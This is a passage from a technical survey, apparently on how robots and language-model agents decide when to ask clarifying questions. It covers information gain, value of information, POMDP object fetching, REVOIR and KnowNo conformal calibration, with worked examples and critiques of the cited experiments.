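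Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the method while the task is under way. Their robot helps someone cook but doesn't know the recipe. A language model keeps a list of likely dishes, based on what the person has said and done, and the robot considers questions about preferences, ingredients or appliances. If the list includes oatmeal and a fruit parfait, asking "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" separates them. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time without questions. With about two questions per session, it was right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model. The study didn't test randomly chosen questions for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from choosing questions well. Like Dogan and colleagues'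 system, the robot treats all answers as equally likely.

Other systems score their candidate questions differently or not at all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model the possible interpretations and their probabilities, has it write several distinct questions, then ranks them by how much the answers would improve the outcome. In *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), a home robot gives GPT-4o pictures and probabilities for the five most likely objects. If the model can't identify the right one, it writes a single question, with no ranking. This is simpler and needs fewer calls to the model, but the system doesn't check whether the answer is likely to distinguish the five objects.

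### Yes/no, a list of options, or an open question

The form of a question limits how much a robot can learn from the answer. In the earlier kitchen example, the robot gives the red, blue and green mugs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "Which mug would you like?" could resolve all 1.49 bits of the robot's uncertainty, while "The red one?" could resolve at most 1 bit. These figures assume that the robot hears the answer correctly. With the speech recogniser from that example, which gets the colour right 80% of the time, the open question gains only 0.61 bits on average. If the robot can tell yes from no 95% of the time, "The red one?" is the better question because it gains 0.71 bits on average.

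The calculation also leaves out an advantage of open questions, which is that a person can answer with a goal that isn't on the robot's list, such as the mug in the dishwasher.

People's preferences depend on what they are comparing. Based on the mug survey described earlier, Williams and Scheutz recommend that a robot name both options when there are two and otherwise ask a yes/no or open question. They also recommend that it show it has understood the person's goal and phrase the question as people normally would. The first recommendation goes a little beyond the evidence, because the survey compared a full list only with "Which mug would you like?" and did not include a yes/no question about a single mug.

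Kwon and colleagues compared yes/no questions with open ones. They showed 20 people pictures of target objects and had them answer a robot's questions about each. All 20 preferred the yes/no questions, and the median yes/no answer took 2.69 seconds, compared with 9.25 for open questions. But participants clicked a button for yes or no and had to type their open answers, so the gap would probably be smaller in speech. Most open answers were three words or fewer, which suggests that typing a long description wasn't the main burden.

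Wrong answers also do more harm when the questions are yes/no. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated user's yes/no answers, their robot's success rate fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. When they changed the relevant detail in 20% of the answers to open questions, the success rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.9%, because the rest of each description was still correct. With this many errors, the robot succeeded almost no more often with yes/no questions than with open ones, though yes/no questions still took much less effort to answer.

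People who need information mostly ask open questions, at least when everything is unfamiliar. In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021), 22 people controlled a robot in a virtual spacecraft and had to put away six tools with made-up names, which lay among 12 other objects. They could text a "Commander", played by a member of the research team. About half of their 1,122 messages contained a question with a word such as "what", "where" or "which". Only 15.3% contained a yes/no question, and 2.8% offered a list of options. One would expect this from people who had never heard of a "sonic optimizer" and so had no candidate object to suggest.

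Participants asked most often about locations ("Where is that one?"), how to do something, such as open a locker, and what objects looked like. Questions about a single feature were usually about colour and hardly ever about size. Among participants who received instructions from the Commander, those who asked more location questions tended to do worse, perhaps because the Commander didn't know where the tools were and so couldn't answer.

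Gervits and colleagues also warn against making robots copy people's questions too closely. A person can make sense of almost any reply to "What does it look like?", but a robot may not be able to match the description to its camera images. It may do better to ask about a feature it can recognise.

### Adding what people find easy to answer

Terashima and colleagues combine information gain with data on which features people notice and remember. Their robot uses a vision-language model to list the candidate objects and describe each one's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. It then asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. If several attributes tie, it uses a ranking based on a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed the picture, and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it.

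People found text most memorable for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for soft toys. They found size least memorable in every category. For the four mugs, however, asking about size is expected to yield 0.19 bits more information than asking about colour. The system would still ask about size, because it uses the memorability ranking only to break ties. Since the difference is small, a robot that expected more mistakes or "I don't know" answers about size could reasonably ask about colour instead. If it had an estimate of how reliably people answer each question, it could make this choice using information gain alone.

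In a test with crowdworkers and 120 scenes from a university campus, the system's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time. The rate was 79.4% when the vision-language model wrote its own question and 73.7% when it had to choose a single attribute to ask about. People also found the system's questions the easiest to answer, giving them an average rank of 1.36 out of 3. For three books, the system asked "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while the model that chose a single attribute asked "Which color book would you like?" The ranking fits poorly with the mug survey, in which most people didn't want to hear three options. Perhaps a short list of colours is easier to follow than three full descriptions, or perhaps people mind a list less when they read it than when they imagine hearing it.

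The experiment had no version that used information gain without the human ranking, so it can't show how much the ranking added. It also tested only one question per scene, used scenes where one well-chosen question was enough, and let people see the objects while they answered. Someone calling to a robot from another room would have to rely on memory, and the ranking might matter more there.

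## Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption

A robot can rank its questions by expected information gain, but it can't decide from the ranking alone whether to ask any of them. It also has to compare how well asking would serve the person with how well acting immediately would.

### The rule and a worked example

Decision theorists solved a general form of this problem in the 1960s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* credits the idea of the value of information to Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) and to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

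Let b(g) be the probability that the robot gives to goal g, and let R(a, g) be the reward for taking action a when the person wants g. If the robot acts now, it picks the action with the highest average reward:

V_act(b) = max_a Σ_g b(g) R(a, g).

If it asks question q first, it will hear an answer y, update its belief to b_y, and pick the best action for the new belief. As with information gain, the robot averages over the possible answers. It then subtracts the interruption cost C(q), which is what the question costs the person in time, attention and annoyance, on the same scale as the reward:

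V_ask(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | b, q) V_act(b_y) − C(q).

The robot should ask when V_ask is greater than V_act. V_ask already subtracts the interruption cost, so this is the same as asking when the value of information, which is the difference between the two before that subtraction, exceeds the interruption cost.

Suppose there are two mugs, and the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the person wanting the blue one and 0.3 to the red one. The right mug is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. If the robot guesses blue, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If it asks and the person always answers correctly, the value is 10. The answer is therefore worth 4.5, and the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting is less than that.

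| Case | Value of guessing | Value after an answer, before the cost | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is right | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.88 bits |
| 10% of answers are wrong | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.46 bits |
| 30% of answers are wrong | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.10 bits |
| Either mug would please the person | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.88 bits |

With 10% of answers wrong, the robot hears "blue" 66% of the time and is then 95% sure of blue. The rest of the time it hears "red" and is 79% sure of red. In both cases it brings the mug it heard, and it is right 90% of the time, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. With 30% wrong, hearing "red" only brings the robot to even odds, so the answer gives it a little information but no reason to switch from the blue mug to the red one.

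The two measures differ most clearly in the last row. Asking would reveal whether the person has the red mug in mind, so the question gains the full 0.88 bits. But if they would be just as happy with the blue one, the robot should bring it without asking.

For two options and a perfect answer, the value of information is (1 − p)(R_right − R_wrong), where p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right. If the penalty for interrupting is 1, the robot with the mugs should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure. If the penalty for a mistake were 90 instead of 5, as it might be with a metal bowl and a microwave, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. A fixed confidence threshold suits only one combination of stakes and interruption penalty, which is a weakness of the simpler rules for detecting ambiguity.

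Slides for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* (2019), a course on engineering decisions, explain that the value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore it, and never exceeds the value of perfect information. A robot therefore doesn't need to think of a question if even a perfect answer wouldn't justify the interruption.

The guarantee depends on the robot knowing how reliable the answers are. If 40% of the answers are wrong and the robot trusts them all, it will average 4, less than the 5.5 it could have averaged by guessing.

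*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies the rule to a real robot that people instruct by speaking and pointing. A vision-language model lists candidate objects and gives each a confidence score, and a geometric model estimates how well each one fits the direction of the pointing finger. The robot combines the two into a probability for each object, keeps the fewest candidates that together hold at least 90% of the probability, and considers yes/no questions about colour, size, shape or position. In one trial where the robot asked a question, two bottles were left with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, which become 0.57 and 0.43 once the robot drops the other candidates. A question that separates the bottles raises the chance of success from 57% to 100%, so the robot should ask unless the penalty for asking exceeds 43% of the reward for success.

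Over eight tasks with three attempts each, the robot made a successful plan 83.3% of the time without questions and 91.7% with them. The difference is two attempts out of 24, so the test shows that the rule can run on a robot but is weak evidence of how much it helps. The design also gives a wrong object a reward of zero, the same as doing nothing, and assumes that people always answer correctly. Because the robot drops the least likely candidates before its calculation, it might leave out a bottle of bleach that has a 5% chance of being the target.

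### A robot that asks "this one?"

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, made asking one of the actions in a POMDP, as in the earlier nursing-home robot Flo, and tested the result with 16 people. Their robot stands behind a table of objects and must hand over the one the person wants. The state consists of the wanted object, which is hidden from the robot, and the object it last asked about, which is visible to it and which it must remember to interpret a "no".

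The robot can pick up any object, which ends the interaction. It can hold its gripper over any object and ask "this one?" It can also wait a moment for the person to say or show more. With six objects, that makes 13 actions.

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right object | +10 |
| Pick a wrong object | −12.5 |
| Point and ask "this one?" | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

Whitney and colleagues first set the costs of asking and waiting to the number of seconds each took, then adjusted them in simulation and a small pilot study, aiming for short interactions and few errors. The costs represent delay more than annoyance.

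These numbers imply a fairly bold robot. Suppose two identical spoons are left and the robot thinks that each is equally likely. Picking one is worth −1.25 on average. Asking about one and then picking is worth about 3.8, on the robot's assumption that 99% of yes/no replies are right, so it should ask. If the person's pointing has already made one spoon 80% likely, picking it is worth 5.5 and asking is still worth 3.8, so the robot should hand it over. The break-even point is about 72%. (This leaves out waiting, which is cheap and sometimes brings more evidence.)

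The robot uses speech and gesture to infer which object a person wants. It compares each word with a short vocabulary for each object. For gestures, it draws a line from the person's head through their wrist and measures how far that line points away from each object. It treats words such as "yes" and "nope" separately, as replies to its last question. Suppose there are two markers and someone asks for one. If they say "no" when the robot points at one marker, the robot concludes that they want the other and picks it up without asking again. This step follows from the belief update, not a programmed rule, since only one object now fits both the request and the reply.

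To choose an action, the robot builds a tree of what might happen over its next two actions, with ten simulated observations at each step. Two actions are just enough for it to ask a question and then pick.

In the experiment, the table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half the participants stood close to widely spaced objects, which made pointing informative. The other half stood 3.2 metres away from objects only 15 centimetres apart. Everyone used three versions of the robot, with 18 requests for each. One version never asked questions, one asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% sure, and one used the POMDP.

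With the crowded table, the POMDP robot was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked and took 0.59 seconds longer on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It was also about a second faster than the robot that always asked. With the spread-out table, all three were right more than 97% of the time, and the POMDP robot was 3.28 seconds faster than the one that always asked. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), Rosen says a robot that is certain shouldn't ask because "it just takes up time".

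At the crowded table, the robot that always asked was less accurate on average than the POMDP robot, though the difference wasn't significant. Whitney and colleagues had expected it to be the most accurate. They blame the speech recogniser, which repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question was another chance for a mistake. In theory an answer can't do harm on average, but the replies the robot received contained more errors than its model allowed for.

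When the robot that never asked was unsure, it could only wait, and the person didn't realise it needed anything, so they both stood there. Asking also lets the person know that the robot is stuck, but the formula doesn't include that benefit unless the designer models what people do when a robot is silent.

### Better questions and longer plans

Asking about one object at a time can be slow when there are many. Brennan (2019), in *Remote Object Fetching with Descriptive Question Asking*, let an object-fetching robot ask about attributes, such as "is it blue?" With six objects, the robot would need at most three questions, compared with five if it could only point. In a first test with three people, the attribute version took 63, 57 and 62 seconds, while the pointing version took 29, 33 and 91. The sample is tiny, but lowering the maximum number of questions did not guarantee a faster handover.

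Brennan noticed that people who can see all the objects describe the one they want in enough detail to single it out. The attribute questions therefore made more sense when the person was in another room and couldn't see what else the robot had found. For that setting, Brennan used six round bowls and included shape among the attributes as a check. As the rule predicts, the robot never asked about shape, since the answer would have been the same for every bowl.

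*Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) describes a later POMDP that combines the two approaches. The robot uses attributes to rule out most objects quickly, then points at one to confirm. The paper also explains that if the robot can ask about any of n objects at every step, the computation needed to plan d steps ahead grows as nᵈ.

Looking only one question ahead takes much less computation, but it can make a robot guess too early. For example, a robot might have to choose among four equally likely mugs, with the same rewards as before (10 and −5), a penalty of 5 per question, and yes/no questions that each rule out half the remaining mugs. Guessing immediately has an expected value of −1.25. Asking one question and then guessing between two mugs has an expected value of 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, so a robot that looks one question ahead will guess immediately. Asking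 is worthwhile only if the robot plans to ask a second question, which would identify the mug for certain and bring the value to 10 − 10 = 0.

### A cost that falls with time

So far, a question costs the same whenever the robot asks it. In practice, a second question ten seconds after the first is probably more irritating than one that comes ten minutes later. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues therefore uses a cost that jumps after each question and then declines. If Δt is the time since the last question and T is the time it takes for the cost to reach its minimum, the cost is

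C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × Δt/T

until Δt reaches T, and C_min after that. The robot asks when the entropy of its belief over n possible dishes satisfies

H > C(t) × log n.

The robot divides its entropy by log n, the maximum for n goals, and asks when the result is greater than the cost C(t). Suppose the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over a minute. For the three mugs, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 94% of the maximum, so the robot asks. When it hears "blue" through its unreliable microphone, the entropy falls to 61%. The robot then waits about half a minute, until the cost drops below 0.61, before it asks again, if it hasn't acted by then.

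This is simple to compute, but it differs slightly from the rule Ghose and colleagues describe. They write that the robot asks when the expected information gain outweighs the cost, but their formula uses the current entropy, which is the most uncertainty any answer could remove. An uncertain robot would therefore ask even if it had no good question. The formula also doesn't account for how much the uncertainty matters. If every likely dish starts with a bowl, the robot could fetch the bowl and watch what the person does next, but high entropy will make it interrupt anyway.

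In the 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions, and its guesses about the dish improved considerably. Without questions, it took 4.90 unnecessary steps per session, for recipes that averaged 22.7 steps. With questions, it took 4.10 using a small language model and 3.12 using a larger one, so the larger model may account for part of the improvement. When the robot had a complete list of the 30 recipes and many ways of making each, it asked 1.23 questions per session and its unnecessary steps fell from 0.12 to zero.

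The reported timing of the robot's last wrong guess is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. When the robot asked questions, its last wrong guess supposedly came 6% to 7% of the way through a session. Its top guess should then have been right at least 93% of the time, but it was right only 75% to 79%.

None of the comparisons used a constant cost, so the experiments can't show whether the declining cost helped. They also can't show whether the questions would irritate people, because the cooks were simulated. Ghose and colleagues also ran three sessions with people from their research group. In one, the robot asked "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?", learned that the person was making a salad, and went on to help, apart from one mistaken attempt to pour oil. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at every step, longer than most questions would take to answer.

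### Simulating the answers in advance

Whitney and colleagues could list every object on the table, but a language-model planner has no predefined list of goals or rewards. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model to estimate each part of the value-of-information calculation.

To represent its belief about what the person wants, the model writes a small set of hypotheses, usually five, in ordinary language. It then scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the method rescales the scores to add up to 1. Statisticians call such a set weighted particles, because a few weighted samples stand in for a distribution too large to write out. After each reply, the model can drop hypotheses that no longer fit and write new ones. The researchers avoided using the model's own probabilities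 for whole sentences because typos and text length affect them too much.

Next, the model writes five possible questions. For each question, it writes the answer that a person holding each of the five hypotheses would give, which makes 25 simulated answers. After each answer, the method updates the belief, drafts the action it would then take, and has the model score that action against the hypotheses. The value of asking a question is the weighted average of these scores, minus a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the answer. The method calculates the value of acting by applying the same scoring to the current belief. The agent asks its best question if asking it has a higher value than acting.

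Expected information gain is a special case of the difference in expected reward between asking and acting. The two are equal when asking carries no penalty and the reward for an action is replaced by the logarithm of the agent's belief in the true goal. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent whose only task is to be sure of the goal.

The researchers built that version too and compared the two on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several remakes. They used a small Llama model and progressively raised the word limit for each message. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions, and its answers never scored above 0.54 out of 1, while REVOIR asked at most 5.6 and reached 0.55. These differences are small, but the usable range is also narrow, since the same model scored 0.49 with no questions and 0.62 when it could see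 the right answer and only had to rephrase it.

This test penalizes a message only if it exceeds a word limit, typically 100 words for the agent and 50 for the person, and the penalty rises in proportion to the extra words. A ten-word question therefore carries no penalty, which is a little odd because most people would find such questions a burden by the fourth one.

### Breakfast with hidden preferences

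The household test used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods in the table used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Known users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
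| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Plain language model | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| REVOIR with whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences and examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
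| Sees the true preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Without any training, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that asked more than 20 questions. An agent that was given the preferences still satisfied only 65.5% of them, so much of the remaining shortfall came from planning, which asking questions could not fix.

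The result for new users is fairer because, in the version with examples, the prompt contains the true preferences of all the known users. For known users, the agent only has to identify which profile matches.

The table also suggests that the ask-or-act rule accounts for only part of REVOIR's improvement. When each hypothesis was a complete profile of a user's tastes and REVOIR had no examples, it did about as well as a plain language model that asked just as many questions. The large improvement came when it kept a separate probability for each preference instead. This seems plausible, because six complete profiles can't cover many combinations of tastes, and a single wrong detail counts against an otherwise good profile. The rule uses REVOIR's beliefs about the user to calculate what an answer is worth, so it won't help much if those beliefs are poor.

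REVOIR was at a disadvantage in the test because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. But the test penalized each question by only 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect meal is worth 1. REVOIR stopped after two questions because its estimated benefit from a third was close to zero, and the test doesn't show how it would behave if questions were a real nuisance.

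### Letting the person correct a mistake

The calculations so far assume that the robot's action is final, but a person can often correct a wrong guess. If the robot wrongly brings the blue mug, it makes a second trip and the person still gets the right one. Let k be the value lost in correcting a mistake, including the wasted trip. Guessing is then worth 10 − 0.3k, and asking is worth 10 − C, so the robot should ask only if C is less than 0.3k. In general, C must be less than the chance of a mistake times k. If k is 5, the limit on C for the mugs falls from 4.5 to 1.5. If the mistake would ruin a microwave, k is large enough that the robot should ask.

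REVOIR adds a term to the value of acting to account for the possibility that the person will correct the agent. For each hypothesis about what the person wants, the model simulates how they would correct the action. The method then estimates how well the agent would do on its second attempt and subtracts a penalty for the correction. To save computation, it assumes that the chance of a correction is 1 minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis.

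This changed the agent's behaviour in the factual question test. With the small Llama model and the lowest word limits, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions when its answer was final and 1.00 when the simulated user could correct it. Agents that reasoned in free text or waited for their entropy to fall asked more questions when corrections were possible, although they had less need to. The researchers report that REVOIR also needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This was true at six of the seven word limits they tried, but at the lowest the total rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24.

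In the same test, GPT-5.4-mini was prompted to reason and then choose whether to ask a question or answer. It asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers didn't improve consistently with more reasoning. Other models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to polish the answer rather than to consider whether another question would help. Yeke and colleagues found much the same with robot instructions, so this is probably a general tendency of these models, at least with ordinary prompts.

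With some reasoning and no questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher than every method that could ask, because it listed the actors from all the versions of the film and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. A robot could similarly bring all three mugs, which might be acceptable, but it can't cook three breakfasts to avoid asking which one the person wants.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss cases like the four mugs, where asking two questions is worthwhile but asking only one isn't. All its results come from simulated users. Its performance held up when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." But when nine people from the researchers' university checked a sample of conversations, they agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections of an answer. It seems real people would let more mistakes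 pass without comment, and a robot that relies on being corrected would not find out about them.

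## Asking whenever a calibrated set holds more than one option

To decide whether a question is worth asking, a robot needs a reward for every outcome and a penalty for every interruption, but its designer may have neither. KnowNo, a method from Ren and colleagues, needs only an error rate, the share of tasks the user will let the robot get wrong. Conformal prediction turns this rate into a confidence threshold, and the robot asks if more than one option passes it.

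### From a list of options to a question

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question so that longer steps don't score lower simply because they are longer. That would happen if a planner scored each possible next step by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The language model reads the instruction, a list of the objects in the scene and a few worked examples, and writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model for the correct letter and uses the probability of each letter as the confidence in that option. In a simulation with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the calibrated sets held 2.17 options on average. With whole-sentence scoring, they held 4.06, and the robot had to ask every time.

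The model's confidence may still be badly off, so KnowNo checks it against a calibration set of N tasks for which someone has labelled the right option. For each task, it computes a nonconformity score,

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's confidence in the right option yᵢ for the task xᵢ. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence. For an error rate ε, the threshold q̂ is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, it is the k-th smallest score, with

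k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are nine calibration tasks and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score. If that score is 0.6, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.4.

| Confidence in the red, blue and green mugs | Options kept | What the robot does |
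|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.42, 0.13 | Red, blue | Asks which of the two |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Red | Brings the red mug |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | None | Calls for help, but has no mug to suggest |

The options in the set also determine what the robot asks. For example, when a robot sorting food couldn't decide between two plates for the peanut butter, it could ask, "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

### Why the error rate holds

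If the new task and the nine calibration tasks all come from the same source, the new task's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold and the right option stays in the set. Ties can only raise this chance. The argument doesn't depend on how accurate the model's confidence is.

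It does require enough calibration tasks, at least 19 for an error rate of 5%. With only nine tasks at that error rate, k would be 10, and there is no tenth score, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

The 80% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. An unlucky draw of nine easy tasks would set the threshold too high and make the robot drop correct options too often. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 tasks and calibrate for a lower error rate than the user requested, so that 99% of such calibration sets would give the promised coverage. For a 15% error limit, they calibrate at about 11%.

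If a person can help, coverage guarantees carry over to task success. When the set holds only the right option, the robot carries it out. When it also holds others, the robot asks and the person picks the right one. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the person says what to do instead. The task fails only if the right option is missing from the set, which happens in at most a fraction ε of tasks. This assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

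The guarantee covers all tasks together, so the error rate on the tasks the robot does alone can be higher. Suppose the robot asks for help in 60 out of 100 tasks and gets all of those right. An overall error rate of 15% would still allow it to fail in 15 of the other 40, or 37.5%.

### Tasks with several steps

If a robot had 85% coverage at each of three steps and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 61% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest confidence the model gives to a correct action. If the model gives the correct actions confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the task's confidence is 0.5 and its nonconformity score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

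The robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and the guarantee still holds for the whole task. This works because the lowest confidence in a sequence passes the threshold exactly when every confidence in it does. But a single hard step determines a task's score, which can lower the threshold for every step and lead to more questions, even at easy steps.

Some tasks have several right answers, such as when either a Coke or a Sprite would do. For these tasks, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option the model is most confident in, so the set usually contains at least one acceptable option. When a task has several steps, the proof also requires the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable option. Someone happy with either drink would have no reason to follow that rule unless the robot told them to.

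### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments mainly with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least confident until their total confidence passes a chosen level. Simple Set uses the same confidences as KnowNo but assumes they are accurate.

| Test and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help |
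|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

In the sorting test, a robot arm had to put three toy foods on two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which were in the prompt. KnowNo and Simple Set had 50 trials each, so the difference in completed tasks is a single trial. The researchers had set Simple Set's level to match KnowNo's planning accuracy in simulation, so the useful comparison is the number of questions. KnowNo asked fewer, but it still needed help in 46 of 50 trials.

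The kitchen robot fetched things, put them away and threw them out. It chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target. The guarantee covered the plan but not the robot's movements, which succeeded only about 86% of the time, so the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the other methods. It asked for help in 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when the direction was vague, and in 79% when the number was vague. At some success rates, it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. When the researchers simply prompted the model to list the plausible options, the robot succeeded in only 35% of the tasks with vague directions.

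Labelling 400 calibration tasks took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is little work for a laboratory. Ren and colleagues imagine that a robot in a home could collect the labels by asking its user, but the user would have to give 400 answers before the guarantee applied.

### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo can meet its target success rate with a weak model by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still found the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the help rate.

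The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot asks about the right tasks. In one kitchen example, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, so it didn't ask. This happened to be what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers, so the robot would also have chosen the top drawer for someone who wanted the middle one.

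Coverage only requires the set to contain the right option often enough on average, which can hide this kind of error. If 10% of users are left-handed, a robot that always assumes users are right-handed could fail every left-handed user and still stay within a 15% error limit. This also helps explain why KnowNo could do well in its own tests but often fail to distinguish ambiguous instructions from clear ones in tests by Ivanova and colleagues.

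The error rate also counts every mistake equally, whether the robot brings the wrong soda or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A user who is worried about the microwave can choose a lower error rate, but the robot will then ask more questions about soda too. The value-of-information rule avoids this by considering how bad each mistake would be. Another approach is to calibrate only on the dangerous cases. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people watch a robot, possibly in simulation, and stop it when it does something unsafe. The method then identifies a region that contains at least a chosen share of the states they would call unsafe. It still counts all unsafe states equally, whether they involve a near miss or a fire.

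### Adding perception and movement

KnowNo assumes its list of objects is correct. If the robot mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, it may have a single confident option and no reason to ask. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, measure uncertainty about what the robot sees separately from uncertainty about its plan. To measure the first, they fix the set at the single most likely label and calculate the error rate this implies, whereas the usual method chooses an error rate and then finds the set. If that rate is too high, the robot looks again.

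In navigation tests, this and fine-tuning on high-certainty examples made the model's outputs up to 40% less variable but raised the chance of meeting the task's rules by only up to 5%. Neither remedy involves asking a person.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gives the person a button to make the robot replan when it doesn't notice a failure.

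*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) is the most direct successor for robot arms. The robot draws ten possible movements from its control policy, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model describe the results in words. The options are therefore things the robot can probably do, plus "none of the above". If the calibrated set holds one movement, the robot carries it out. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

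Yuan and colleagues also changed the score. They calibrate on the acceptable option the model is least confident in, so the set has to contain all the acceptable options and the robot is less likely to guess what the person left unsaid. But this would also make a robot ask "Coke or Sprite?" when the person would be happy with either.

Before calibration, the model lists the possible intents θ behind the instruction L and combines its confidence in each option y under each intent:

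P(y | L) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) P(θ | L).

For example, someone might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model that scores them directly will probably choose that hole. If the model has to account for the possibility that the person may be left-handed, it assigns some probability to "none of the above".

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, and learning from corrections added another 15 points in both tasks on the real robot. Each condition had 20 trials, so each gain amounts to only three more successful trials. The guarantee assumes that the written descriptions match what the movements would do.

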